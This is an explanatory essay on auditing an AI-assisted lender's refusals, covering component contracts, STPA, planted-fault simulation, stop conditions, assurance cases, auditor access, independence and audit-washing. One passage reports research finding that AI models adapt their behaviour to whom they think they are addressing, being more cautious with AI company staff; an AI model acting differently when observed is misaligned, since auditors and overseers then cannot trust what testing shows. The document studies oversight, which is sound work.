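Writing this down exposes mismatches before anyone runs the system. If the document model guaranteed only a figure for "pay", nothing would support the agent's assumption that the figure was monthly income. Reid and colleagues give an invented example from a power cut. One agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. Another tells the public that power is back to normal, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. A contract that defined "stable" could have prevented this.

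Software can enforce some of these terms on every file, for instance by rejecting an income without a pay period. Others can only be guaranteed statistically. If a decision is good whenever every component meets its contract, the share of bad decisions can't exceed the sum of the components' failure rates, however the errors overlap. With four components that each fail in no more than 0.25% of files, at most 1% of decisions would be bad.

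But to prove this with 95% confidence for all four components at once, the auditor would need about 1,750 files without an error for each component, or 7,000 tests in total. Re-performing 300 finished decisions and finding no errors would support the same 1% limit directly. Component tests may cost less per file because software can compare the answers automatically, but contracts are more useful for finding mismatches than for calculating the total error rate.

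### Looking for hazards in the whole chain

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control and not only as failures of parts. At the lender, it would have four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as refusing a qualified applicant, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as a wrong income in the file.
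2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each step, and what information comes back to them.
3. For each action, ask whether it could do harm if someone omits it, does it in the wrong circumstances, does it too early or too late, or stops too soon or continues too long.
4. Work out what could lead to each harmful action.

The underwriter's signature is harmful when the income figure is wrong. The underwriter might sign because the only income figure on the screen came from the document model. Complaints about fortnightly pay might go to the operations manager and never reach the underwriter. This analysis would reveal the problem even if the document model met its 99% target.

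COSO's profile of workflow orchestration, where AI agents coordinate multi-step tasks, covers some of the same material. It lists risks such as routing rules that let someone approve their own work, misapplied policies and unapproved changes. It recommends naming a steward for each process, testing unusual cases and requiring several people to approve changes. In its example, a system sends audit files to reviewers by expertise, and a wrong tag sends one to a junior employee. The steward then adds a second check for high-risk files. An STPA team might have found the problem beforehand by asking what happens when a file reaches the wrong reviewer.

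Neither STPA nor COSO's list of risks gives an error rate. The results of both depend on who does the work, so two teams could find different hazards in the same chain.

### Simulation and planted faults

Reid and colleagues call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing". The lender would build a copy of its chain with the real models, prompts and tools, and run a set of invented applications through it, each several times. COSO also recommends simulating routing changes before they go live.

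Rare failures may never appear in an ordinary simulation, so the tester should also plant faults. Suppose the lender changes the income in 200 files to imitate real misreadings, and 140 of the changes lead to a wrongful refusal. That is 70% (95% confidence interval about 64% to 76%). If the document model makes this kind of mistake in 2% of files, about 1.4% of applications would end in a wrongful refusal because of it. The lender could also cut off the vendor's score, delay it or make two agents disagree, and see whether the chain stops or carries on with bad data.

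This method can prove that a fault spreads, but its estimate of the failure rate depends on how closely the simulation resembles real work. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated rate by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less realistic tests. A factor of three would raise 1.4% to 4.2%. That is more cautious, but the factor would be chosen by judgment rather than measured.

### Staged release and live monitoring

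Reid and colleagues recommend following the simulation with tests in a realistic but isolated environment, then a small pilot with extra supervision, and then full use with monitoring. The lender might limit its pilot to 500 applications for loans under $5,000. The extra supervision can make the pilot look too good, because people may catch problems that they would miss at higher volume.

Each stage needs a stop condition that the lender sets in advance. Suppose the lender tolerates bad decisions in 2% of files and re-performs 200 of its 1,000 files each month. It could stop if it finds nine or more bad decisions in a month's sample. If the true rate is 2%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in four years. If the rate jumps to 6%, the first monthly check has about an 85% chance of triggering a stop.

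Someone also has to decide what stopping means. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses, like the halt in trading during the 2010 crash, or a return to an earlier strategy. At the lender, stopping could mean going back to the previous version of the agent or having underwriters decide without it. Only delaying refusals would not help, because qualified applicants would still not get their loans.

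Live monitoring can reveal a problem sooner than a monthly sample. COSO suggests tracking overrides, escalations and the share of automatic approvals that follow the rules. At the lender, a sudden rise in refusals of applicants paid fortnightly would be a strong warning. But these signals can stay steady while decisions are bad. If the document model has misread fortnightly pay since its first day, none of them will jump, so the lender also needs the re-performed sample.

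### Putting the evidence into an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that connects a claim to the evidence for it. Engineers have long used them for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. The lender's main claim might be: "While the chain keeps its tested configuration, no more than 2% of refusals contradict the credit policy." Its supporting claims could include these:

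| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The chain is still the one the lender tested | Version logs, and test files sent to suppliers every week | A supplier changes a model between tests |
| The components agree on what the data means | Contracts, with automatic checks on every file | A new kind of payslip that the contracts don't cover |
| Misread incomes rarely lead to refusals | Planted copies of real misreadings | Underwriters are more alert during the test |
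| No more than 2% of refusals contradict the policy | 150 re-performed refusals without an error | The people re-performing them use the extracted income |
| The lender can stop in time | A rehearsal in which it paused the agent | The stop condition doesn't measure the error that occurs |

The last column matters most, because people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review later found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The lender should have someone outside the project attack the argument, and should record which objections remain unanswered.

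### Fixed configurations or continuous assurance?

On a strict view, an auditor can vouch only for named versions of the models, prompts and tools, used on specified kinds of application. Reid and colleagues support much of this view. They advise retesting any agent after a software update, and argue that changing a prompt's wording effectively creates a different agent.

The opposing view is that such assurance expires too quickly to be useful. COSO notes that models, prompts and data can change often, and recommends that risk assessment and monitoring be continuous or become more so. The lender refuses about 320 applicants a month, so collecting 300 refusals to re-perform takes almost a month. If it changes a component every two weeks, no configuration lasts long enough for that test.

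Continuous monitoring can combine evidence from several configurations, but the average may hide a bad one. Suppose four versions run for two weeks each, and three make errors in 1% of decisions while the fourth makes errors in 9%. The average over the four periods is 3%, but people who applied while the fourth version was running faced three times that rate. Monitoring also finds many errors only after they have harmed someone.

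The lender could combine the two approaches by defining in advance which changes it may make without a new audit. It might allow small edits to the agent's prompt if the new version passes a fixed set of test files, but require a full retest for a new language model. The auditor would then examine the tested configuration and how the lender controls changes. This works only if the test files cover whatever the change breaks and suppliers disclose their updates. Monitoring would still be necessary even if the lender changed nothing, because applicants, payslips and the economy change.

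The disagreement matters much less for decisions the lender has already made. An auditor can re-perform a random sample of last year's refusals, whatever mixture of versions produced them and however their errors were correlated, but the result applies only to last year. For next month, the auditor can only say what the evidence supports if the chain stays within its limits, and how soon the lender would probably notice if it didn't. With the monthly check described above, a jump in bad decisions from 2% to 6% would mean about 40 extra before the lender's first chance to stop.

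## What stops auditors from vouching for decision quality?

Suppose the lender hires two audit firms and gives each the same 300 refused applications. The first checks every file against the credit policy and finds three mistakes (1%). The second asks a panel of experienced underwriters which applicants they would have approved, and the panel names 24 (8%). Both firms did careful work, and the lender can publish whichever report it prefers.

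### No agreed criteria

Nobody has settled which criteria a lending decision should meet. Even for the most powerful AI models, no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

American bank regulators have started to fill the gap that their April guidance left on AI agents. A newer framework from the OCC (2026) helps bank examiners evaluate generative and agentic AI, including its use in credit decisions. But it defines assurance as evidence that controls continue to work, and most of its 16 components give examples of what to consider instead of tests, so two examiners could follow it and still disagree about whether the lender's refusals were good decisions.

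Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, propose a permanent body to write and keep revising audit methods, similar to the standard-setters in financial accounting. They argue that fixed standards are harmful because different bodies publish inconsistent ones, and because AI changes so quickly that a standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year. They also want the people whom a system harms to help decide what auditors examine, so refused applicants might have a say in whether the 1% or the 8% counts.

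Manheim and colleagues acknowledge some risks seen in pharmaceuticals, where industry has sometimes captured its regulators and inconsistent national rules have raised costs, especially for poorer countries. Others put more weight on stable standards. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that common standards make audits easier to compare. If a board changed its criteria every few months, nobody could tell whether the lender had improved since last year.

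There is less reason to keep revising criteria for decisions than tests of models. A test of what a language model can do may soon be obsolete, but the criterion "the income figure matches the applicant's documents" applies whichever model reads the payslip. A lending board could start with such criteria and revise only the methods of testing them. Until such a board exists, the lender's auditor should name the criteria in the report and, where two reasonable ones give different results, include both.

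### Access

An auditor needs at least what researchers call black-box access, which means being able to submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters, training procedures and source code. Diakopoulos also lists "outside-the-box" access to the context around a model, and notes that an auditor may need access to several companies. For the lender's refusals, the context matters most, because the payslip and the credit policy can show that a refusal was wrong, which the document model's parameters can't do.

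Documents alone may not be enough for an audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. At the lender, the operations manager could explain in five minutes what happened to two complaints about fortnightly pay, but an auditor with only the files might never find those complaints.

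The lender can order its own staff to cooperate with an audit, but access to the vendor depends on the contract. An audit clause gives a customer, or an auditor acting for it, the right to inspect the vendor's records, test its system or interview its staff. A useful clause also covers the vendor's own suppliers, sets a deadline for answers, lasts as long as applicants can challenge a refusal, and lets the auditor report what it finds. A small lender may not be able to negotiate these terms with a large vendor. The usual alternative is for one auditor to examine the vendor and share the report with all its customers. This is cheaper, but the report typically covers the vendor's controls, not the scores the vendor gave this lender's applicants.

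Readers may have little to check even when an auditor gets generous access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal evidence but could redact anything non-public. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a list of what it could and could not discuss. The lender's auditor should insist on the same right, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the vendor has cut anything from the report.

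### What outsiders can find without access

Uninvited outsiders made some of the best-known discoveries about biased algorithms. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits journalists, academics and campaigners with findings on tenant screening, hiring and criminal justice that led to lawsuits, recalls and redesigns. NIST, the American standards institute, had tested facial recognition software for years but measured differences between demographic groups only after an outside audit, Gender Shades. NIST then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

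Outsiders could investigate the lender by asking refused applicants for their letters and payslips. Suppose 60 people with fortnightly pay respond, and for 45 of them the lender's stated debt ratio is about twice the true one. That would show that the lender made at least 45 errors and suggest the cause. But people who suspect a mistake are more likely to respond, so the responses wouldn't give an error rate, and outsiders couldn't use them to vouch for the lender's refusals in general.

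Submitting invented applications would give more control, but it might be illegal, and the agent might not treat a tester like a customer. Krywko writes that the research lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that AI models adapt their behaviour to the person they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, though models tended to be more cautious with AI company employees. Re-performing past refusals avoids this problem because the agent drafted them before any auditor arrived. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor with access should both re-perform past refusals and submit invented applications.

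### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If the lender chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the lender. Raji and colleagues warn that companies can also distort an honest audit if they control its publication. They cite conflicting accounts of an audit by the consultancy ORCAA for HireVue, a hiring-software company.

The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't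 show which mattered most. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than judgments about loans.

Lenders could copy this arrangement by paying into a regulator-run fund that assigns auditors and has a second firm repeat the audit on a tenth of the files. A single lender can't set that up, but it can have its board hire the auditor instead of the head of consumer credit, and it can commit, before anyone knows the result, to publishing the report.

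A firm that both advises and audits has a further problem. If its consultants designed the lender's payslip check, its auditors would be judging their colleagues' work. The auditors' own technology can create the same conflict. In November 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published guidance on sharing insights from AI tools with the companies under audit. The FRC warned that this can threaten independence but didn't ban the tools (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*). It also told firms not to overhype their AI to sell extra services (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*). At the lender, an auditor whose software spots the fortnightly pattern should report it and leave the repair to someone else.

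### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones. It has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
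3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work;
4. an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

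Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece from the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules on auditors. Desai's criticism is convincing, because the two-page accord leaves a great deal open. She recommends minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, but this needs more caution because it would favour firms like hers that are already accredited.

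One signatory, Anthropic, has published its own terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible, but the company under assessment wrote them, and the other five signatories can write different ones. Close contact between auditors and the company creates another risk. Anthropic gives METR's team employee-like access, and the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

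The accord would do little for the lender's applicants even if every company kept its promises. An auditor could conclude that the controls on a language model work well without looking at any loan the model helped refuse.

### Skills, and the auditors' own AI

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. For the lender, that means people who know consumer credit, document models, language-model agents and sampling. Few small audit firms will employ all of them. Desai suggests combining technical evaluators with assurance professionals, since neither group is automatically qualified to judge a whole system.

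Internal auditors may be no better prepared. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that most organisations now have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. Internal audit often finds errors in AI output, but only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

Auditors also use AI themselves. The Financial Reporting Council's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the UK's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, some of which use AI. It found "no formal monitoring" to quantify the tools' effect on audit quality, as quoted in Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025). Scottish Financial News's *FRC: Major accounting firms using AI without quality oversight* reports that the firms mainly tracked how much staff used the tools. KPMG's head of audit quality replied that the effect on quality is "a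 subjective matter" and that the firm was close to its target of giving every auditor AI for every engagement.

The finding dates from June 2025, and the firms may have improved since. But the effect can be measured more objectively than KPMG suggests. A firm could plant 40 known errors in old audit files, give half its teams the tool, and count the errors each team finds. Before hiring a firm, the lender should ask for such results and ask which language model the tool uses. If the lender's agent uses the same model, the auditor may miss the agent's mistakes.

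### How long a conclusion lasts

A conclusion about refusals from January to June stays true of those months, but it becomes a weaker guide to the present each time something changes. Suppose the lender or a supplier makes an important change every six months on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that nothing important has changed t months after the audit is:

e^(−t/6)

The chance that the lender's system has not changed since it was tested is 61% after three months and 14% after a year. Some auditors now retest more often. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountancy body AICPA and the certification company AIUC that combines a review of controls with quarterly tests of AI agents. At the lender, quarterly tests would still leave a 39% chance of an untested change by the end of each quarter.

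An audit report should therefore state both an end date and the events that would end it sooner. For the lender, they might be these:

| What changes | What the auditor should do again |
|---|---|
| A new document model or language model | Re-perform a fresh sample of refusals |
| A new debt ceiling or score cut-off | Review the policy, and test files close to the new limit |
| The vendor's scores shift on the weekly test files | Find out why, and re-perform refusals that depended on the score |
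| Underwriters get many more files a day | Plant errors again to see how many they catch |
| More applicants of a kind that the systems handle badly | Sample that group separately |
| Errors in the monthly sample exceed the tolerance | Repeat the whole audit |

The fifth event is easy to miss because the software doesn't change. Suppose 20% of refusals are wrong among applicants paid fortnightly and 0.5% among everyone else. If applicants paid fortnightly account for 4% of refusals, the overall error rate is about 1.3%, within a tolerance of 2%. If a large local employer switches to fortnightly pay and their share of refusals rises to 10%, the error rate rises to about 2.5%, above the tolerance. The lender would have to notice the change and tell the auditor, so the contract should require the lender to report all six events.

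### Audit-washing

A weak audit may be worse than none. The German Marshall Fund uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that give false assurance about problematic or illegal practices because they are inadequate or lack clear standards. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with an American regulator. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several Google services during the same period. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals, whereas an audit, in the Fund's usage, compares it with external standards.

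Even a tough audit may change little. In a report published in 2020, two civil rights experts hired by Facebook called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and it had no obligation to adopt any.

Diakopoulos replies that audits only supply information for others to use. On this view, the Facebook audit supplied the information it was meant to, and others failed to act on it.

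An example shows when each side is right. Suppose half of all lenders make good decisions, and a weak audit passes 95% of the good lenders and 80% of the bad ones. A lender that passes then has a 54% chance of being good, barely above the original 50%, while a lender that fails has an 80% chance of being bad. A fail from a weak audit is therefore worth acting on, but readers learn almost nothing from a pass. Weak audits do harm when readers treat a pass as clearance and when clients publish only passes, as some employers in New York appear to have done. Publishing every result, along with what the auditor left out, would prevent much of this harm.

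### Two conclusions about the lender

Suppose the lender refused 1,920 applications between January and June. The auditor checks the list of refusals against the log of applications, draws 300 at random and re-performs them from the original documents. One refusal contradicts the policy, and it is the one caused by the misread payslip. The auditor could sign this today:

> In our opinion, fewer than 2% of the lender's 1,920 personal-loan refusals between January and June 2026 contradicted its credit policy. We re-performed 300 of them and found one contradiction, where the lender had treated fortnightly pay as monthly. Only 12 of the 300 applicants were paid fortnightly, so we give no conclusion about that group. We did not assess the policy, whether refused applicants would have repaid, or any decision after 30 June.

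With one error in 300, the auditor can rule out error rates above about 1.6% with 95% confidence. The agent's missing drafts don't matter here, because the auditor compares the final refusals with the payslips and the policy. The third sentence is essential, because one error in 12 is compatible with an error rate as high as a third. The standard is the lender's own policy, so by the German Marshall Fund's definition this is closer to an assessment than an audit.

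The lender's marketing department would probably prefer this one:

> In our opinion, the lender's refusals are fair, its underwriters provide effective oversight, applicants can rely on its process, and AI has improved its lending decisions.

The auditor couldn't vouch for any part of the statement. "Fair" has no agreed measure, and the result for fortnightly pay gives reason to doubt it. Signatures don't show that oversight is effective, though a test with planted errors could settle that within a few months. "Can rely on" is a promise about systems that the lender and its suppliers may change next week. A trial to find out whether AI has improved the decisions could take nearly three years, and the lender would probably have replaced the agent by then.
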